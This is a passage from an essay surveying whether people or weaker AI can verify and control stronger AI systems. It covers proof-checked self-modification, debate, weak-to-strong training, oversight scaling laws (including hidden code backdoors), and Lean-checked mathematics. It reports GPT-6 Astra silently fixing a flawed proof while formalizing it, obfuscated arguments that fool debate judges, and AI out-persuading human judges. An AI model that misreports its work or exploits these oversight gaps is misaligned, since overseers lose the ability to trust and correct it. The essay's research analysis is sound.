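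Moser and colleagues also consider gates that accept a change only when it comes with a proof that it is an improvement. Such a gate never accepts a bad change if its proof system is sound, but it must miss infinitely many good ones. This limitation is much less serious than it sounds, because a gate can be useful without accepting every good change. Safety alone is not enough, since a gate that rejected everything would also be safe. The gate's usefulness depends on whether people or machines can find proofs for enough useful changes.

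Amin (2026) built a small system of this type, described in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*. It is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and it can change the rules by which it runs them. Anyone, including a language model, may propose a change, but it takes effect only if a small proof checker confirms that everything that worked before still gives the same result. The system accepted a rule that multiplies the numbers in a list such as 2 3 4, giving 24, because 1 + 2 still equaled 3. It refused a rule that would have doubled every numerical answer. The conditions for accepting a change can also be changed, subject to another check one level up.

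The guarantee is limited, since a machine that keeps all its old answers could still do something harmful with a new ability. But it covers changes that nobody had thought of when Amin built the gate. She hoped such systems would become practical because language models can now write both proofs and programs, and people need to trust only the checker.

### Alexander's theorem

Samuel Alexander, a mathematician at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, proved a stronger result about designers and successors in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019). The paper considers agents that do nothing but list facts they know, forever. They know every logical consequence of what they know and are never wrong. Alexander proves that if one agent knows both another's code and that everything the other knows is true, the first is more intelligent.

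Alexander measures intelligence with ordinals, which extend counting past the finite numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes the first infinite ordinal, *ω*, then *ω* + 1, *ω* + 2 and eventually *ω* · 2, and there is always a larger one. He names ordinals with computer programs. A program names the smallest ordinal greater than all those named by the programs it prints:

- A program that stops without printing anything names 0.
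- A program that prints the program for 0 names 1.
- A program that prints the program for 1 names 2.
- A program that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever names *ω*.

An agent's level is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal it knows a name for. Alexander thinks this captures something about intelligence because naming much larger ordinals means repeatedly spotting a pattern and finding a way to go beyond it.

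As a small case of the theorem, suppose a successor can name 0, 1, 2 and every other finite number, but nothing larger, so its level is *ω*. Its designer knows its code, and can therefore write a program *P* that runs the successor and prints every program the successor lists as the name of an ordinal. The designer knows that the successor is truthful, so it knows that everything *P* prints names an ordinal. *P* therefore names an ordinal too, the smallest one greater than all of those, which is *ω*. Since the designer can name *ω*, which the successor can't, the designer's level is at least *ω* + 1.

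The same construction works however large the successor's ordinals are. It also shows why an agent can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness: if it knew both, the agent's level would have to be higher than itself. Alexander credits this result to the logician William Reinhardt.

Alexander says that an agent "totally endorses" another when it knows the other's code and truthfulness in this way. Since no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, a chain of agents in which each totally endorses the next must end. The chain can still be extremely long, because one that starts at *ω* must drop to a finite number at the next step, but that number could be a billion. As with the weakening systems *T*₅, *T*₄ and *T*₃, each agent can approve only agents that know less than it does.

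Alexander takes this as a reason to doubt Good's idea that machines will design ever more intelligent machines. A designer would presumably know its successor's code and want the successor to believe only true things about mathematics. He quotes Gödel's remark that "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures". He claims only to have shown that runaway growth isn't inevitable, not to have ruled it out.

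The weak point is the assumption that the designer knows the successor to be truthful. A designer can want a truthful successor, or even build one, without knowing that it is truthful. Suppose someone who is certain only of ordinary arithmetic writes a short program that lists every consequence of the standard axioms of set theory. If those axioms are true, the program can name far larger ordinals than its author can, yet he can't be sure that its output is true, even though he knows all of its code. The theorem allows him to build something more intelligent than himself, in Alexander's sense, but implies that he cannot then know both its code and its truthfulness.

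Language models are even further from meeting the theorem's conditions. Their makers have the code but can't know that everything a model says is true, because some of it is false.

A successor may also learn things after its designer has finished building it. Alexander answers that the successor will have made only finitely many observations at any moment, so one could tell the designer what they were and then compare the two. But this compares the successor with a better-informed designer. The original designer may have known none of these observations when it built the successor, so the theorem no longer limits what it could build.

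Alexander's measure of intelligence also has limits. He admits that some very intelligent people have never heard of ordinals, and compares the measure to IQ, which also puts people on a single scale that can't capture everything. His agents have unlimited time, so thinking a million times faster than its designer doesn't raise a machine's level. Deep Blue has no names for ordinals, so its level is 0. The result about endless chains of endorsement doesn't depend on accepting the measure, but it still depends on each designer knowing its successor's code and knowing that the successor is truthful.

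Alexander makes an exception for designers who collaborate in secret. If two agents each write part of a third and hide their part from the other, neither knows the whole code, so the third could be more intelligent than both. He compares this to a principle in biology that no line of organisms can reproduce asexually forever. If the two designers later exchanged their parts and came to know that their creation was truthful, they would count as more intelligent than it, even though it hadn't changed. So the theorem is about what designers know of their creation and doesn't limit what they can make.

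### From unpredictable to uncontrollable

Some people, of whom Yampolskiy is the best known, infer from this that nobody could control a superhuman machine. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he observes that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before investing in it, and that nobody has done this for the control of advanced AI. He concludes that the problem is not solvable, and that people can hope at best for AI that is "safer", not 100% safe.

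Yampolskiy deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution for the hardest case would also work for easier ones. This is true, but failure in the hardest case doesn't show that the easier ones are hopeless. He grants that people can verify a tic-tac-toe program line by line and control it completely. He expects that technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case, and holds that partial safety isn't enough where extinction is possible. Yet engineers can't guarantee that a bridge or an aircraft is 100% safe either. If AI can't be guaranteed safe, people need to know how small they can make the risk, and a proof that the risk isn't zero doesn't establish that.

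Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky, himself a pessimist, objecting to the claim that safe AI is impossible in theory. That claim covers every possible design for a mind, including those nobody has thought of, so a single counterexample would refute it.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre asks how people could control something they "can neither understand nor predict". He also relies on Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which the number of responses available to any regulator limits how well it can control outcomes. Suppose there are 12 possible disturbances, a regulator has 3 responses, and for any given response, each disturbance leads to a different outcome. However well the regulator chooses, at least 12/3 = 4 outcomes remain possible. It would need at least 12 responses to guarantee a single outcome. On this argument, overseers can't keep a superhuman machine in check if it can do vastly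 more things than they can respond to.

The law is sound, but it applies only to differences that matter to the outcome. A thermostat can only turn the heating on or off, yet it keeps a house warm in widely varying weather because nearly all cold days need the same response. A working off switch has only two positions, but it stops a machine with a trillion possible actions as surely as one with ten. The law is a serious obstacle when each dangerous action needs its own remedy, for instance if reviewers have to find a different hidden flaw in each of a thousand programs. Even then, people can use other machines to expand their range of responses, much as Ashby's designer multiplied a small selection into a large one.

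*Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power* lists five requirements for meaningful control: people must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Understanding is the only one that Vinge's principle clearly threatens. The other four depend on whether the machine will resist, which is why the essay treats control as a contest between people and a faster, more capable opponent. Whether it resists depends on its goals. A chess player can't predict the moves of a stronger player, but will probably lose if that player is an opponent and win if that player is a partner.

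Being able to predict a program doesn't ensure control over it. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $460 million in 45 minutes because of an algorithm that was not superintelligent.

Fox mainly discusses a mathematical argument for uncontrollability that Alfonseca and colleagues published in 2021. The argument starts from Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Given any harmless program, someone could write a new one that runs it and does something harmful if it ever stops. A perfect checker for harm could then determine whether the original program stops by checking whether the new one is harmful. Turing proved that this is impossible in general, so there can be no perfect checker for harm.

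Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to any property of what a program computes, unless all programs have it or none do. Fox argues that the theorem does not always cover the traits people want in a machine, such as being moral or contained, so it can't show in general that nobody can decide whether a machine has them.

Even where these results apply, they have little to do with how intelligent people are. Fox argues that no physical device can compute anything that a standard computer with enough time and memory couldn't. If so, a superintelligence couldn't build a perfect checker for harm either. The same view casts doubt on Moser and colleagues' claim, made in favour of human oversight, that their theorem doesn't constrain a gate that consults a person. If a brain does nothing that a computer couldn't, a program that defeats a human reviewer is possible too, though it would have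 to contain a working model of that reviewer.

All these results concern methods that have to work for every program. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends them to systems that can modify themselves in any way a computer can carry out. Designers don't need a method that works for every program, because they can choose a machine for which they have a proof and reject any they can't decide about.

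A property that no method can decide for every program may be easy to prove for a program designed with the proof in mind. For example, no method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. But if a programmer runs that program inside another one that counts its steps and cuts it off after a million, it's certain to stop, even if the programmer doesn't understand anything about it. Similarly, Deep Blue's programmers could have proved that it would make only legal moves by having it choose from a list of them, even though they couldn't predict which one it would choose.

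Proofs are harder to find for the properties people care about, because a property like "does not harm anyone" has no exact definition, unlike "makes only legal moves". A proof also describes a machine in a simplified world, which may differ from the real one. Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment in which a genetic algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead produced a circuit that used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A proof that the circuit could get a signal only by generating one itself would have been correct for the circuit on paper but not for the real one.

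## Whether weaker judges can check stronger systems

People can check a machine's work piece by piece even if they can't prove anything about the machine as a whole. If checking takes less ability than doing, they could supervise a machine more capable than they are, contrary to the limited-designer argument. Researchers use "scalable oversight" to mean methods that let people, or weaker AI systems, supervise work they could not do themselves.

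Factoring is the standard example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. Someone looking for two smaller numbers whose product is 8,051 can try dividing it by each prime in turn, and will succeed on the 23rd try, with 83. Confirming that 83 × 97 is 8,051 takes only one multiplication. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives a much larger case, in which one person multiplies two primes of 1,000 digits each and another has to recover them. Checking an answer takes about a million one-digit multiplications, which a computer does in a split second. Finding the answer is practically impossible, and much of the internet's encryption depends on that.

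People can check a number's factors by multiplying them, regardless of who found them, how they did it, or whether they are honest. If all work could be checked this way, people could safely accept it from a machine of any intelligence.

Some everyday work is partly like this. Building a site like Instagram takes engineers many years, but any visitor can quickly tell whether it works, as Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. The visitor can't tell whether the site stores passwords safely, though. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that people are bad at finding the bugs in a large program. But if a second AI points out a possible bug, a person can judge whether it is real much more easily than they could find it themselves. A reported bug, like a pair of factors, gives the judge something definite to test, while a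 claim that a program has no bugs does not.

### Questioning a prover

In the 1980s, computer scientists developed interactive proofs, which let a weak verifier test claims it could never derive itself. The verifier does this by questioning a powerful prover that it does not trust.

Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend then says whether he swapped them. She will always be right if the colours differ, but if they are the same she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 right answers, the man can be nearly certain that the colours differ, although he still can't see the difference.

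In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other people's work, proved that this kind of questioning can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The verifier needs little time, but the prover may need an enormous amount of computation.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei applied a related idea to AI. Two AI systems give different answers to a question and take turns arguing, a person decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. Irving and his colleagues hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one.

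An example with receipts shows why that might be true. A company has about a million receipts, and one debater gives a false total for them. The judge has no time to add them up, so she asks that debater for the total of each half of the pile. If the overall total is wrong, either the two halves don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong too. The opponent points to a wrong half, and the judge asks for the totals of its two halves. After 20 rounds they reach a single receipt. The first debater loses when the judge reads it and sees that the amount he gave is false, and she has had to do only 20 additions.

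Irving and colleagues proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE. Without the debaters, the same judge could handle only problems in NP, where a correct answer comes with evidence that is quick to check, as in factoring. They also ran a small experiment in which the judge, a program, had to name a handwritten digit from only six pixels of its image. When an honest debater and a liar chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. They called the experiment basic and said that much more research was needed to find out whether debate works with human judges.

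### Wentworth's objection

The alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects the general principle that checking a solution is easier than producing one in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks people get this idea from problems in NP, which are defined as those whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder. For example, anyone can write a program that stops, such as one that prints "hello" and ends, but Turing proved that no general method can determine whether any given program stops.

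Christiano replied that most people's intuition that checking is easier than doing comes from everyday experience, not from NP. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. He thought Wentworth had shown only that borderline cases can be hard to check. Someone who orders a six-inch pile of sand may need precise instruments to check one that is 6.0000001 inches high, but can instead ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who can't tell whether a program they received stops can ask for another.

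A reader pointed out that this is less reassuring when the maker is an adversary. The checker's method then has to work for anything the maker might submit, because the maker will look for cases where it fails. A checker can see that a borderline pile of sand is borderline, but a deceptive program would look like an obvious success.

Other participants argued about whether buyers can judge the quality of what they buy. One side said that a customer who orders part of an app can't easily check that the code has no security holes, that stating exactly what the code should do takes about as much work as writing it, and that non-experts don't know which questions to ask. The other side answered that hidden faults in a refrigerator matter to this dispute only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing them.

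Wentworth is right that checking work isn't always easier than doing it, but a judge who delegates work can often require a form that she can check. For example, if she accepts only programs with a built-in step limit, she doesn't have to solve the halting problem to know that they will stop. Wentworth's objection is much stronger for work that nobody knows how to put into a checkable form, such as a plan for aligning the next AI system.

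### Training strong models with weak supervisors

Another approach is to train the strong system on the judge's verdicts, even though some will be wrong, and hope that it will do better than the judge. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human judge.

The researchers first trained a small model, about as capable as GPT-2 (a language model from 2019), on correct answers to a task. This weak supervisor then labelled new examples, with many mistakes, and the researchers trained GPT-4 on its labels. They also trained GPT-4 on correct answers to see how well it could do with a perfect supervisor. Their main measure was how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's score and GPT-4's score with a perfect supervisor was recovered when GPT-4 learned from the weak labels. If the weak supervisor scores 60%, GPT-4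 with a perfect supervisor scores 90%, and GPT-4 with the weak supervisor scores 75%, it has recovered half of the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap. Burns and colleagues then changed the training to reward GPT-4 for keeping answers it was confident about, even when the supervisor disagreed, which raised the figure to nearly 80%. GPT-4 could outperform its supervisor because it already had most of the ability it needed. The supervisor's labels only had to show it which task to do, and its own knowledge could override many of their errors.

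The method worked much less well on other tasks. On chess puzzles, it recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors. In predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the basic method recovered only about 10%. The last result is discouraging because this task was the closest to alignment, since developers use such predictions to train chatbots to behave as people want.

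Burns and colleagues also gave two reasons their experiment might be easier than supervising a superhuman model. GPT-4 had probably seen people do similar tasks in the text it learned from, whereas nobody will have written examples of superhuman work. And a very capable model might predict its human teachers so well that it learns their mistakes.

Theoretical work has since clarified when a strong model can outperform the weak model that supervises it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the strong model's error is lower than the weak model's by at least the amount they disagree. If the weak model's error is 0.25 and the two models' answers differ by 0.10 on the same measure, the strong model's error is at most 0.15. According to the paper, the weak model must also be fairly accurate and well calibrated, and a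 strong model trained too long on the weak model's labels will start to copy its errors.

A weak supervisor can bring out abilities that a strong model already has, but doing so doesn't show whether the model is using them honestly.

### How the odds change with the gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) measures how a weaker system's chance of overseeing a stronger one falls as the gap between them grows. It treats oversight as a game between the two and rates them with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. A player rated *d* points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)). With a gap of 400 points, roughly the difference between a strong club player and a grandmaster, the weaker player's expected score is 1/11, or about 9%.

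A model's rating in a particular oversight game can differ from its general ability rating. Engels and colleagues assumed that the game rating stays flat while a model is too weak to play, rises linearly with general ability, and levels off once the model has mastered the game. An overseer can be much weaker than the model it oversees and still have good odds of winning if its task is easier than escaping oversight.

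They fitted this pattern to four games:

- **Mafia**, a party game in which players try to identify the hidden killers among them
- **Debate**
- **Backdoor Code**, in which one system hides a flaw in a program and the other looks for it
- **Wargames**, a simulated conflict

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates that when a system is 400 Elo points above its overseer in general ability, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The estimated rates fall further when the system is stronger.

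Debate gave overseers a large advantage, since they did far better than the 9% success rate that an equivalent skill gap would allow in chess. They had almost no advantage in Wargames and Backdoor Code. The Backdoor Code figure is the most worrying, because people already have to review code written by AI.

These are only games, and a developer could combine several kinds of oversight. But even the best figure is about the odds of a coin toss, which is far too low for a machine that could cause a catastrophe.

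Engels and colleagues also studied whether a chain of overseers would help. People would use a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next. Each gap is smaller, but every step has to succeed. If overseers have no advantage and the total gap is 400 points, a single step succeeds 9.1% of the time. Two 200-point steps each succeed 24% of the time, but both succeed only 5.8% of the time, so splitting the gap lowers the chance of success in this example.

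If the overseer's task is easier by the equivalent of 400 points, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, the chance that all succeed falls to 52%. There is therefore a best number of steps, and a chain helps only when oversight is already easier than escaping it.

### Debates that nobody can follow

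*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) provides the best early evidence for debate with human judges. The judges answered questions about a long story they had not read. Two debaters who had read it argued for different answers and could quote passages from it. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they instead talked to a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. A comparison of human debaters with less skilled AI ones suggested that skill makes debate more reliable but makes a single expert more misleading. If that holds at higher skill levels, debate should become more reliable as AI improves.

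However, the judges lacked only the story, which they would have understood if they had read it. A person judging a debate about superhuman physics would also lack the concepts, and more quoted passages might not help.

Another problem with the original theory is that the honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. For a problem of size 100, that could mean 100² (10,000) steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰).

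A harder problem is that the honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. In the example of the receipts, the opponent could always find the wrong half by adding it up. But if a dishonest debater presents an argument with 100 plausible steps, one of them false, and neither side can tell which, the honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere. The judge checks a few steps, finds nothing wrong and sides with the dishonest debater. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it arose unplanned in experiments around 2020.

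*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) tries to solve this by giving the two debaters different jobs. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how probable each one is. Alice then picks one and claims that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and they debate that claim in the same way.

Bob no longer has to find the mistake. If he gives each of 100 steps a 99% probability of being correct and treats them as independent, he gives the whole argument a probability of only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To beat him, Alice has to show which step's probability is wrong and in which direction. She can't do that reliably if she doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she gains nothing by making an argument whose flaw even she can't find.

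However, the method can also make honest arguments look doubtful. If all 100 steps are certainly true, Bob's 99% estimate for each is wrong by only one percentage point. Alice may be unable to demonstrate such a small error, yet together these errors cut the estimated probability that the conclusion is true to 37%. The method therefore requires "stability", which means roughly that small errors in the estimates must not change the conclusion much. Without stability, an honest Bob can still defeat a false argument, so the method is less useful but not less safe. It's unclear how many of the arguments that people care about are stable.

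The judge's time is less of a problem in theory. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that the part of a debate a judge must inspect can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the problem's size, much as a million receipts took only 20 rounds. But the theory assumes that the judge decides the last small question correctly. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) challenges that assumption. Its debaters received one plan that fixed the evidence and conclusion and another that set the style, so an argument's wording could change while its facts stayed the same. If a judge's verdict changes when only the wording does, the judge is reacting to something other than the facts.

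### Mathematics as a test case

Machine judges work best in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model, on 372 families of related results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. About 42% of the main results have such a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

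A Lean proof is a chain of steps, each of which must follow by fixed rules from axioms or earlier steps. A small program called the kernel checks the chain, applying the same rules whether the proof comes from a student or from a machine far more capable than any mathematician. If the kernel has no faults and the author has not added axioms or left gaps, the formal statement follows from the accepted axioms. A mathematician then has to read only the statement, which may be a few lines long even when the proof runs to hundreds of pages.

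Without such a checker, errors got through in some of the unformalized manuscripts. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three came from a cluster without Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

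Even a low error rate could matter here, because the model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If it produced convincing but wrong solutions to 1% of them, that would be 40 wrong results, or more than a tenth of the 372 families.

The release also makes speed an issue in the dispute between Wentworth and Christiano. The average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If a referee needed two weeks for each manuscript, all 722 would take one person about 28 years. Human mathematicians may well find these proofs easier to check than to discover, and might never have discovered them. But the machine produces proofs much faster than people can check them, so people are limited as judges by their speed.

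Poor writing also makes checking harder. According to ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior mathematician tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it out as an editor. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, Infobae reported in *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

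### What the proof checker leaves open

A proof checker can't verify that the formal statement is the one people meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can prove that *n* − 5 is never negative, even though this is false in ordinary arithmetic. A statement can also include conditions that nothing satisfies, and then its proof is correct but useless. People have to catch such mistakes by reading the statement and all the definitions it uses.

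A valid Lean proof does not show that the written proof beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example with *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, which is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of this that factored *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, while *p*(0) is 1. The correct factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to put the bad proof into Lean, the model used the correct factors without saying so and returned a valid proof, which a reader could have mistaken for confirmation of the original argument.

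Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a real case, the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem (a question about the equations of fluid flow) that OpenAI had announced in September. The paper presenting the solution states a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. They conclude that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper's proof, but they don't claim that the proof is wrong.

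Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a great deal to someone who reads the paper to learn why, because no machine has checked its explanation.

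In late October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it. The physicists have said that they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before they release it, so the release of one of the model's most important results depends on whether they can follow the proof.

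Most of the aims of alignment are harder to check than any of this. Mathematicians agree on how to state the Navier–Stokes problem, but nobody has formally defined what it means for a machine to be honest or to keep pursuing what its users intend. Whether a machine does these things also depends on the world, which no set of axioms describes. Some smaller tasks can be checked formally, such as confirming that a program meets a precise specification. Interpretability might eventually let people inspect a model's aims directly.

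A mistake in the formal statement would also do more damage in AI development than in mathematics, where it only produces a different theorem. A developer who formalizes an aim badly faces the danger that Wiener saw in training a machine on a war game.

### Judges who can be talked round

Where no mechanical check exists, a person has to weigh what the machine says. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to worry about that. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems and people tried to change participants' minds. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the human experts chose their own issues, did research in advance, practised for hours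 and could win £1,000 bonuses.

This doesn't show that AI can convince people of anything, or that false claims are as easy to argue for as true ones. In a debate, both sides would also be equally skilled at persuasion, so some of the advantage might cancel out. The danger is greater when a person relies on one machine's account of its own work. If she finds the account convincing, that is only weak evidence that it is true, because a skilled machine could convince her either way.

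Hackenburg and colleagues traced the advantage mainly to the amount of information AI can produce quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. Judges could therefore set similar limits, but they would then receive less information from a machine that may have a complicated case to explain. They could also read the machine's written reasoning instead of its arguments, but OpenAI warned in its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model's written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.
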